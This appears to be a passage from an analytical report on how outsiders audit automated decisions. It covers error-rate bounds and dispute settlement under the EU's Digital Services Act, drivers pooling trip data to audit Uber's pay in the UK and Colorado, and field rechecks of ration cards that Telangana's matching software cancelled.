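They start from the fact that a platform admits a mistake when it reverses a removal on the original evidence and under the original rules. There must be at least as many wrongful removals as there are reversals of this kind, whoever chose to appeal. Some reversals are not real admissions, for example when the user supplies new evidence or the platform restores a post as a goodwill gesture. Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number of those that the platform later reversed, and *ε* the share of reversals that were not real admissions. Then

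error rate ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R* ÷ *D*

In the paper's example, a platform promises that no more than 3 per cent of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. If all the reversals are real admissions of error, at least 4.7 per cent of the removals were wrong and the platform has broken its promise. To rebut this, it would have to show that at least 36.2 per cent of the reversals were not real admissions, which would reduce the number of proven mistakes to 30,000 or fewer.

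Because users appeal only some decisions, this minimum can be lower than the true error rate but cannot be higher. In the earlier example, 6,000 reversals would show an error rate of at least 0.6 per cent, when the true rate was 2 per cent. A low count of reversals therefore does not prove that a platform makes few mistakes. A platform could also lower the count simply by rejecting more appeals.

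The reversals counted must come from the removals included in the total. A platform that also counted posts restored in bulk after a software fault could appear to have broken a promise it had kept. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise checking the records before blaming the moderation.

An outsider cannot run this test on a platform today, mainly because the DSA does not require platforms to promise an error rate in advance. They must publish accuracy figures afterwards, but the law does not define accuracy. A platform may calculate it from the share of decisions that users failed to overturn, and comparing that figure with appeal records would be circular. The published figures are also hard to interpret. In the data that Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook reported an accuracy of 100 per cent and a recall of 52 per cent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that a system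 catches, so by Facebook's own figures its software missed nearly half. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for users' posts.

The method counts only mistakes that a platform admits, so it misses any that the software and the internal reviewers both make. Outside bodies can find some of these because they rule on decisions that the platform has refused to change.

### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

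The best figures on implementation come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) describes User Rights' two measures of effectiveness.

- The institutional measure is the share of cases in which the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights recommended. It was 64.9 per cent overall, near 90 per cent for TikTok and about 13 per cent for Meta's platforms.
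- The complainant's measure is how often people get what they asked for, either because the platform gives way early or because it carries out a ruling in their favour. It was 69 per cent for TikTok, 53 per cent for LinkedIn and below 7 per cent for Meta's platforms.

The institutional measure is higher because it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change. Suppose a platform faces 100 disputes. It concedes 20 at once, and User Rights upholds its decision in another 30. User Rights overturns the remaining 50 decisions, and the platform carries out 10 of those rulings. The institutional measure is then 60 per cent and the complainant's measure 30 per cent, but the platform has carried out only 20 per cent of the rulings against it. Eder and colleagues do not report this last measure, which is the closest of the three to the implementation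 rate used for the other cases.

Both measures show a very large gap between TikTok and Meta. Part of the gap may come from rulings that User Rights made without seeing the content. Of the disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66 per cent ended in a decision based on missing information, nearly always in the user's favour. A platform has some reason to ignore a ruling made without seeing the post, but that reason is weak when the platform could have supplied the post.

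Appeals Centre Europe cannot calculate a comparable rate because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did after a ruling. It does have some information on the three organisations with more than 1,000 reviewed disputes, all about posts that platforms had left up. The centre ruled against the platforms in 68 per cent of these disputes but knows of only "a handful" in which a platform carried out the ruling. In the other cases, the platforms either rejected the decision or did not reply. Most of the posts the centre found in breach of the rules are still online.

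### Who benefits from the figures

The organisations that publish these numbers have a stake in the results. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. A high overturn rate suggests that people need dispute bodies, and a low implementation rate supports the case for making platforms co-operate.

Dispute settlement bodies also have a financial reason to take as many cases as they can. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) point out in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the platform pays the body whichever side wins, and that all eleven certified bodies are currently free for users. The law allows bodies to charge users a small fee, but users choose where to go, and a body that charges will lose them to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected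 it. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

Sullivan and colleagues are not neutral either, since they write from the perspective of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms on the subject. But they have found a weakness in the evidence for the system. In 2018 and 2019 Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside dispute resolution in a laboratory game and found that it made platforms' decisions more accurate. In their version the ruling was binding, and complainants paid a significant fee, refunded only if they won. The EU adopted neither condition in the form they tested, so the experiment is poor evidence that the present system improves moderation.

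There is still a strong argument for free access, because a fee would deter people with good cases as well as bad ones. The fee structure cannot explain why a platform withholds a post after the user has complained.

In 2025 a YouTube spokesperson said that the Appeals Centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data" and that YouTube had its own appeals system, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. Dawn's version of the story reports that the centre had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube later agreed terms for sharing data and sent its first posts, so the privacy objection could evidently be resolved. It still maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

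Platforms sometimes say that they cannot find the content that led to an account's suspension. The centre replies that users have supplied all the details that the platforms agreed were necessary. Some platforms also argue that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeated violations, which the centre disputes. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

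### Single posts or the whole system

A ruling under Article 21 settles only one dispute. TikTok accepted that a Romanian user's post was not hate speech and followed the Appeals Centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the "strike" from the account, but the same classifier could make the same mistake the next day. The centre does not add general comments on policy to its decisions. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use rulings to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems or to retrain reviewers, but neither they nor the Appeals Centre gives an example of a platform doing so.

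Large collections of rulings can still reveal faults in a system. digiQ, a Slovak association, submitted posts that attacked Roma, migrants, gay people and religious minorities. Most were in Slovak, and had either got past the platforms' automatic filters or not been assessed. The centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84 per cent of the digiQ cases it reviewed. Because digiQ chose the posts, this rate does not show how much Slovak hate speech the filters miss, but it gives a regulator good reason to ask. The regulator could compare the cases with the accuracy figures for Slovak that the DSA requires Meta to report. TikTok and YouTube reported theirs by country instead of by language.

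Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, sees this as the main value of non-binding rulings. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe and was the founding director of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. He argues that the rulings are evidence of "systemic risks", which very large platforms must assess and reduce under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Article 35 lists carrying out the rulings as one way to reduce these risks. The centre sent examples from digiQ and two other organisations to the Commission and national regulators in spring 2026. There is no sign yet that a platform has changed a rule or a classifier as a result.

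Regulators have begun to look at the dispute system itself. In the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (June 2026), ten of the dispute settlement bodies asked regulators for guidance on matters including the sharing of content. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, carried out by outside researchers and published in November, identified problems with information exchange, fees and implementation. It concluded that the system works but depends on good-faith co-operation. It did not assess whether any platform had broken the law.

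The clearest change to a platform's systems so far came through the European Commission's own enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of Meta's promises legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Facebook and Instagram users must be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta must also simplify its internal appeals, and has four months to make the changes.

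These commitments concern how people complain and do not change Meta's moderation rules or classifiers. They will probably lead to more complaints, including from people who would previously have given up. Meta's overturn rate may then rise or fall even if its moderation stays the same.

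## Ride-hail drivers who pooled their data to audit pay algorithms

Uber drivers in the United Kingdom and Colorado combined their trip records to check the company's whole pay system. Uber had not invited either audit and had no duty to act on the results. In the UK, researchers found that drivers earned less per hour after Uber changed its pricing, but could not prove that the new pricing was the cause. In Colorado, a union used the drivers' figures when it negotiated a state law on pay disclosure.

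### What one driver cannot see

Uber originally paid UK drivers by time and distance and kept a fixed commission, first 20 and later 25 per cent of the fare. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and drivers say it covered the whole country by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it has not disclosed.

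The share of the fare that the company keeps is its take rate:

take rate = (passenger's fare − driver's pay) ÷ passenger's fare

One driver learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32, so the platform's take rate was 50 per cent. Under the old 25 per cent commission, the driver would have received £48.

Drivers used to learn what passengers paid by asking them, but Uber has since banned this, and the app does not show drivers the fare. Even a driver who knew every fare could not judge the system from their own records. A bad month might come from bad luck, a quiet district or a habit of turning down jobs, and distinguishing these from a change in the algorithm requires the records of many drivers over several years.

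Data protection law in the UK and the EU offers a way to get those records. Anyone can make a data-access request, which obliges an organisation to hand over a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, makes these requests for drivers who authorise it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used the replies to audit Uber's pay. The 258 drivers who volunteered their data had made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

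Each reply contained 40 to 45 disorganised files. The researchers wrote software to join them, and removed or disguised names before analysing the pooled data. The files included passengers' fares but no trip number to link a fare to a payment, so the researchers matched the two by time.

Drivers who make these requests receive the records themselves, whereas the journalists in Amsterdam had only remote access to the city's data. But the drivers depend on Uber to answer fully. Binns and colleagues warn that getting replies from platforms often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to see their data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*.

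### How drivers shaped the measures

The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years and regularly spent days in its office. They showed early graphs to 15 drivers and asked them what the audit should measure.

The drivers cared most about what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal had also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a job, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Drivers who saw a graph of hourly pay calculated both ways called the tribunal's version "the real line", so the audit reports both.

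Drivers suspected that Uber was keeping more than 25 per cent of fares and that a wave of new recruits had left everyone waiting longer. Some believed that turning down a poorly paid job led the system to offer them fewer jobs afterwards. The researchers therefore also examined take rates, waiting time and the share of offers each driver accepted, which the usual fairness measures would not have covered.

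### Pay before and after dynamic pricing

The drivers had no agreed standard for fair pay, so the audit compares the new system with the old one. The pay figures cover the year before and the year after February 2023. They are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct fuel, insurance or other costs.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
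| Hourly pay, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept from fares per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Hourly pay fell by 14 per cent on the tribunal's definition of working time but by only 3 per cent on Uber's. Dividing one hourly figure by the other shows that drivers spent about 60 per cent of their working time on jobs in the first year and 53 per cent in the second. With no change in pay per job, the extra waiting alone would have cut hourly pay on the tribunal's definition from £22.20 to about £19.60, roughly four-fifths of the fall. Uber could have caused the extra waiting by recruiting too many drivers, even if it had kept the old pay formula.

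Uber's take rate was fixed at 25 per cent under the old commission but now varies widely. Uber keeps more than half of the fare on some trips and loses money on others. Uber had said that its share was stable on average, and the unchanged mean supports this. But because Uber now takes a bigger share of expensive trips, it can keep much more money overall even if the average rate stays the same. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £30. A flat 25 per cent gives Uber £10 in total. If Uber takes 10 per cent of the first fare and 40 per cent of the second, the average rate is still 25 per cent, but Uber collects £13.

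This is how Binns and colleagues explain the 38 per cent rise in what Uber kept per hour. The rise is probably smaller in real terms, because the paper mentions no inflation adjustment for this measure. The paper compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024. The researchers could not use the months in between because Uber had stopped recording the passenger's fare in the same field.

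The best evidence on individual drivers comes from 114 who worked throughout both years, since their results do not depend on who joined or left. Average hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this drop as larger than the one across all drivers, which seems inconsistent with the £3.14 fall in the table, but the figures for the 114 may not be adjusted for inflation. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

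The audit's claim that pay became unpredictable is less convincing. The researchers trained models on one year's trips, used them to predict pay in another, and scored them by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, while one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers could no longer use what they had learned to predict what a trip would pay. Yet a model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023 and 0.83 for 2024, and it should have failed too if the old patterns had disappeared. The −54 may reflect an unstable model more than a change in Uber's prices.

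### Volunteers, timing and Uber's reply

Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, so the audit covers roughly one in 400. Self-selection is a bigger problem than the small sample. The drivers had signed up with a campaigning organisation, and the replies in the audit date from October 2023 onwards, after the new pricing had begun. Drivers whose pay had just fallen had the most reason to join, which would exaggerate the average fall even though the sample roughly matched other drivers in age and sex.

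Comparing one year with the next also cannot isolate the effect of the new pricing because, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge, passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period. London got the new system before the rest of the country, so researchers could have compared it with cities still on the old one if Uber had published the rollout dates. The changes in take rates are easier to attribute to the new pricing because the rate was fixed under the old system.

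An Uber spokesperson said, "We do not recognise the figures in this report," according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop in pay* (2025). The company said UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. Total earnings can rise because more people are driving or because they are working longer hours, so the increase does not rebut the audit. Uber could settle most of the argument by publishing hourly pay for all its drivers, with waiting time included. The researchers have published their code and data, so Uber could also show where it thinks they went wrong.

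### FairFare and the Colorado law

Drivers in Colorado pooled their data through a shared tool instead of access requests. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built the tool with a local labour union and describe it in *FairFare* (2025). They first proposed a code in the car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid, but union members rejected it because a passenger's complaint could lead to a driver losing their account. Instead, drivers sign in to Uber through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records, and FairFare collects the fares and pay for their past and future trips. Each driver sees their own take rate, and the union gets totals for all participating drivers.

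The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed data on 76,625 rides from January 2017 to November 2024. Uber's average take rate was 30 per cent. In a survey, participating drivers guessed on average that Uber was taking 55 per cent, when the actual figure for them was 33 per cent. That was still more than the 21 per cent they thought would be fair.

The 30 per cent is not comparable with the UK figure because FairFare counts the fee that Uber charges the driver instead of subtracting the driver's pay from the fare. If a passenger pays $20, and $12 goes to the driver, $6 to Uber as its fee and $2 to taxes, FairFare records Uber's share as 30 per cent, while subtraction gives 40 per cent. FairFare also leaves out rides on which Uber lost money, which raises its average, whereas the UK researchers included them.

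The union wanted the data to support a new bill after an earlier one failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists that time because the lobbyists could cite internal figures. The new bill, Senate Bill 24-75, became law on 5 June 2024. Two union officials told the researchers that FairFare had helped them decide what to argue for and had backed up drivers' stories in the negotiations. Rides with take rates of 80 per cent or more were especially useful.

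This is much weaker evidence than a measured change in pay. It comes from one joint interview with two people who had campaigned for the bill and wanted to keep working with the researchers, one of whom was a part-time organiser for the same union. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and they cannot trace any wording in the law to their data. The bill might have passed without FairFare. Even if FairFare was decisive, showing drivers what passengers paid does not by itself raise drivers' pay, and the law sets no maximum take rate.

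The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) has required companies since 1 February 2025 to show both driver and passenger, on one screen after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. Drivers can therefore work out the take rate for a trip themselves. The law also regulates deactivation, which means blocking a driver from the app for 72 hours or more. The company must normally explain its reasons within 24 hours. The driver then has 30 days to challenge the decision, and the company has 14 days to reconsider it, with some exceptions. The company decides the challenge itself, though a driver support organisation can represent the driver. The organisation is independent of the companies but funded by them at up to seven cents a ride.

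No evaluation of the law appears to have been published, so its effect on pay is unknown. Take rates in the FairFare data had already fallen from about 44 per cent in 2021–22 to about 24 per cent in early 2024, before the bill passed, so comparing rates before and after February 2025 would not be enough to show the law's effect. A better test would be to compare Colorado with states that have no such law, which the organisers have asked for. FairFare may be able to support this comparison, since more than 500 drivers across the country had contributed data by November 2024.

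### Disclosure, fines and a collective claim

Uber began showing UK drivers its average weekly take rate in December 2024 or January 2025; Binns and colleagues give both dates. The audit came out in June 2025, so its publication cannot have prompted the change, though drivers had been complaining for much longer. The weekly average does not show how much Uber took from any one trip.

Uber also calculates its share differently, deducting passenger discounts and outside charges. Suppose a trip has a full fare of £20, the passenger pays £16 after a discount, and the driver gets £14. Uber's share is £6 by the audit's method and £2 by Uber's. Uber has a reasonable case, since it never received the other £4, but a driver comparing the two figures needs to know that the methods differ.

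Courts and regulators have had more power over Uber than the audits have, but their decisions so far concern data and dismissals, not pay. In a case that Worker Info Exchange brought over two dismissed drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that trade secrets do not justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithm's decision. Uber did not comply, and in October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

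A separate complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers went to the French data protection authority in 2020. It led to three fines from the Dutch authority, which was responsible because Uber has its European base in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French authority, lists them:

- €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly
- €290 million in July 2024, for sending personal data outside the EU
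- almost €825 million, announced in August 2026, for deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human involvement.

Uber said that it would appeal against the last fine. The complaint had taken six years to get that far.

Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective claim over pay at the Amsterdam District Court in September 2026. The claim relates to about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (2026). It alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates work through automated decisions that European data protection law forbids, and seeks compensation and an order to stop. Uber rejects the allegations, saying that it prices each trip on details such as distance and destination and does not adjust the offer to an individual driver's behaviour. The UK audit did not test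 whether Uber adjusts offers in this way, because that would require comparing what it offered different drivers for the same job.

The claimants estimate that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026). The consultancy Oxera produced the figures for Worker Info Exchange International, which commissioned them for the case, and the litigation funder Innsworth Capital is paying for the claim, according to Litigation Finance Insider. The court has yet to test the estimate or issue a ruling.

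### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has tried to make this kind of checking routine. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app, including ride-hailing and food delivery. These companies must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that companies must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems.

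At least every two years, the company must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. It must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the company must take steps to prevent it from happening again, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. No similar duty required companies to act on the findings of the UK drivers or the Colorado union.

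However, the company carries out the evaluation itself, much as Oakland's police write their own annual reports. Representatives who see only the evaluation's conclusions will be in a weaker position than drivers who hold the trip records. The duty to change the system may also not cover the UK audit's main findings, because a higher take rate or longer waits could be bad for drivers without breaching their rights.

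Only four member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth is apparently Lithuania, which appears with those three in the keywords of a Hungarian news report, Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The directive does not apply in the UK, where drivers must still rely on access requests.

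## Field checks of cancelled ration cards in Telangana, India

Some automated decisions can be checked in person because they depend on facts a visitor can see, such as whether a family has a car. The Indian state of Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards, and its software had matched some poor families with other people's cars. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check cancelled cards in the field. By July, officials had processed 205,734 applicants and found 15,471 of them eligible, but the state kept using the software.

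### How the software links a family to a car

A ration card entitles a family to subsidised grain. To qualify in Telangana, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city, and no member may own a four-wheeled vehicle, have a regular job or run a business. Officials used to check eligibility through visits and documents. In 2016 the state began requiring them to also consult Samagra Vedika, which combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, describes this history.

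Names and addresses vary from one database to another, so the software has to judge which records belong to the same person. Engineers call this entity resolution. The state has not published its design, but Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual stages:

1. Blocking. The software cleans the records and groups those that might match, so that it can ignore most pairs. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing each with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons.
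2. Matching. The software scores how alike two records are. Samagra Vedika appears to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name.
3. Clustering. The software groups all the records that it attributes to one person.

The threshold is the minimum score that counts as a match. Suppose "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" score 0.8. They would be treated as the same man at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.85. But the higher threshold will miss some real car owners whose names differ between databases.

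One common way to choose is to put a price on each kind of error. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly refusing a family and *M* the cost of feeding an ineligible one. Refusal is then the cheaper choice on average only if the probability that the family is ineligible is greater than

*W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

The cut-off is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, and 90 per cent if a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as the other error. Amnesty International is concerned that a government which buys such software to save money will give too little weight to the harm of wrongful refusals (*W*). Nobody outside the project can tell whether Telangana did, because the threshold is secret.

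Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her ration card in 2016 and applied for a new one. In 2021 officials refused because Samagra Vedika had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a local non-profit, she traced the car to its real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but refused her again, saying her family earned too much. The Pulitzer Center investigation found that this was untrue.

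Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the software but not to agree with it, so a busy official had little incentive to visit a family like Bee's.

### How many cancellations involved the software

In June 2020, the state told the Telangana High Court in an affidavit that it had cancelled 1,861,171 ration cards since 2014, according to The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020). About 1,171,000 of those cancellations took place in 2014, two years before the food programme began using Samagra Vedika, so the software can have played a part in at most about 690,000, or 37 per cent.

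The true number is probably lower, since the state had 17 tests for removing people and several did not involve cars or income. Officials cancelled some cards as duplicates after linking them to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and others because nobody had collected the grain for six months. Two families in the court case lost their cards for this second reason. Both told The Caravan that they had tried to collect the grain, but the shop's fingerprint reader had not recognised them. This is also a failure of automation, but a better matching threshold would not have prevented it.

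### What the courts ordered

Outsiders had little chance of checking the software itself. The state refused reporters' requests for the source code and data formats, saying that the vendor, Posidex Technologies, had rights over them. Amnesty International spent a year preparing to test EntityMatch, the general product behind Samagra Vedika, with invented records, but the price of access was too high. Even a successful test would have covered a different version of the software from the one used in Telangana. Critics there had to work from the outcomes, unlike the journalists in Amsterdam, where the system's operator was willing to run their code on real records.

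Field verification suits that position because a visitor can compare the reason for a cancellation with the household's actual circumstances without access to the code. This works well when the reason is car ownership, but less well when it is income, which a family can understate and an official can overestimate.

S. Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, challenged the cancellations in the High Court in April 2020, during the pandemic lockdown. The state had sent the families no notice, so many learned of the cancellation only when a shop turned them away. An official told The Caravan anonymously that sending notices for so many cards was impractical, and that the department issued a new card if a genuine family complained.

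In May 2020 the High Court told the department to reissue every card it had cancelled without notice. The two families with the fingerprint problem still had no cards in August. In March 2021 the court dismissed Masood's petition because the lockdown had ended.

On appeal, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to verify in the field all the ration cards it had cancelled under 2016 central government directives, and to consider families' representations "without undue delay". The court also ordered the state's chief secretary, its most senior civil servant, to disclose what field checks officials had made before the cancellations and what they did after the order.

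The court's order legally required the state to act, a power that Amsterdam's citizens' council and Oakland's commission lacked. But the court left the checking to the state whose decisions were in dispute, and appointed no outside observer. The order also did not mention the software, although The News Minute reported that Masood's lawyer had blamed a computer algorithm at the hearing. The order's scope is unclear. It refers to 1.9 million cancelled cards, but it may exclude the large group from 2014 if it covers only cancellations under the 2016 directives.

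### What the 7.5 per cent measures

The state received 491,899 applications for a recheck. The latest public figures, from July 2022, allow three calculations.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, as a share of applications processed | 15,471 ÷ 205,734 | 7.5% |
| Found eligible so far, as a share of all applications | 15,471 ÷ 491,899 | 3.1% |
| Found eligible so far, as a share of all cancelled cards | 15,471 ÷ 1,900,000 | 0.8% |

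Each card covers about three people, so the approvals affect nearly 50,000 people. The Reporters' Collective, the newsroom that carried out the investigation, reports "over 15,000" people, apparently counting each application as one person.

The 7.5 per cent figure in the Pulitzer Center account is the share of processed applicants whom officials found eligible, so the account's conclusion that at least 7.5 per cent of the cards were wrongfully rejected is too strong. Applicants are a self-selected group, like the users who appeal against social media moderation. Nobody would apply on behalf of a card in an invented name, so the rate among applicants may be higher than among all cancelled cards. It could also be lower, because some wronged families had moved away, given up or never learned of the recheck, and others had already obtained new cards.

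The number of approvals is not even a strict minimum for the number of wrongful cancellations, because families' circumstances could change after they lost their cards. A family that sold its car in 2020 could qualify in 2022 even though the state had rightly cancelled its card in 2016, and a family wrongly cut off in 2016 could be refused because it now earned more. If other officials treated applicants as they had treated Bee, some of the refusals were also wrong.

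The state had claimed that its system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. The investigation treats the recheck's 7.5 per cent as proof that the real error rate was much higher, but both figures could be correct because they have different denominators and cover different mistakes. The 7.5 per cent includes families who lost their cards for reasons unrelated to Samagra Vedika.

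A random sample would have produced a better estimate from far fewer visits. If inspectors checked 1,000 cancelled cards chosen at random and found 75 wrongful cancellations, the true share would probably be between about 5.9% and 9.1%. They would need to judge whether each family was eligible on the date its card was cancelled, and record the original reason for the cancellation. The state could then separate false matches from failed fingerprints and find out which part of the process to repair.

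### Individual cards and the matching system

The recheck helped some families, at least on paper, but approval did not always bring food quickly. In November 2023 the High Court found another Hyderabad woman, Maher Bee, eligible after the software had wrongly listed her family as owning a car, and said she could have a card when the state next issued new ones. In January 2024 Bismillah Bee was still waiting, after more than seven years without rations.

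That month the state invited new applications and kept Samagra Vedika to screen them, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, said that the algorithm now filtered out up to 95 per cent of spurious applications, compared with 84 per cent before. Engineers may have improved it, but he described no test or change to the matching rules. The figure also covers only ineligible applicants, so a system could reach 95 per cent and still refuse thousands of eligible families.

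Ranjan said Al Jazeera had found only one genuine applicant whom the system had excluded, but Al Jazeera's reporters had visited three families from the court petition and confirmed a false match in each case.

The procedure around the software later changed. *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that civil supplies teams began visiting new applicants at home to look for vehicles and check electricity bills. These visits should catch false matches with a car, provided the team's finding overrides the database's. By July 2026 Telangana had 10.5 million ration cards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*, up from about 9 million before the new applications. Some wrongly excluded families have probably gained cards as a result, but the total also includes families applying for the first time. There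 is no public evidence that the state changed the matching threshold because of the recheck.

### Social audits under the rural jobs law

India already had a more public form of field check, the social audit, though it has mostly tested the honesty of officials and not the accuracy of software. The rural jobs law of 2005, known as MGNREGA, guaranteed paid manual work to rural households and required village assemblies to audit the projects. Andhra Pradesh, which included Telangana until 2014, built the most systematic programme. From 2009 an autonomous body within the state's rural development department ran it. Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, describe the procedure:

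1. Disclosure. The audit team demands the project records, including the lists of who worked and what they earned.
2. Training. State and district auditors recruit local people who work on the scheme and train them for two days.
3. Door-to-door checks. Over about a week, the auditors visit the workers on the lists and ask whether the entries are true. They also inspect the worksites to see whether the materials on the bills went into the project.
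4. Public hearing. The auditors read out the complaints, witnesses confirm their testimony, and the officials responsible, who must attend, can answer.
5. Follow-up. The presiding officer records who was to blame for each confirmed irregularity. Since 2010 a separate vigilance office has tracked what the state does about it.

A ration-card applicant in Telangana had to persuade an official in private. In this process, auditors visit the people named in the records, including those who would never have complained, and the official has to answer in front of them.

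Afridi and Iversen studied up to three rounds of audits from 2006 to 2010 in 300 village councils across eight districts, five of which are now in Telangana. The table shows how the number of confirmed irregularities per village council changed from the first audit, adjusted for trends over time and differences between places.

| Type of irregularity | Average in first audit | Change by second audit | Change by third audit |
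|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and employment | 4.6 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| Materials | 0.4 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| All types | 5.1 | +2.5 | +2.7 |

Detected irregularities therefore did not fall. Only the increase in materials cases is statistically clear, while the others could plausibly be due to chance. There is weak evidence that the amount of money in each wage case fell modestly.

More detection can mean more corruption or better auditors. Afridi and Iversen tried to separate the two by allowing for yearly trends and by repeating the analysis with only the audit teams' own complaints, which should depend less on villagers' growing confidence or fear. Their main results held, and suggest that officials moved from wage fraud, which workers notice, to materials fraud, which is harder to see. The study found that repeated audits brought no measurable fall in corruption after the first one. Because every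 district had audits, there were no unaudited villages for comparison, so the study cannot show how much corruption there would have been without audits.

Villagers were best at checking what they knew firsthand. In the first round they filed 80 per cent of the wage complaints, while the audit teams filed 80 per cent of those about materials. As with a false wage entry, a family falsely matched with a car knows at once that the record is wrong. Villagers would be less able to judge whether the software had treated one religious or language group worse than another across the state, because that would take pooled data and some statistics.

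Auditors found an average of 10,289 rupees missing per wage irregularity and 28,786 per materials irregularity, adjusted for inflation. These figures do not show how much the state recovered. Until 2010 the state had only a weak procedure for acting on the findings. Afridi and Iversen conclude that audits need deadlines, named people responsible for follow-up and credible punishment, since an official who keeps the money after a public hearing has little reason to stop.

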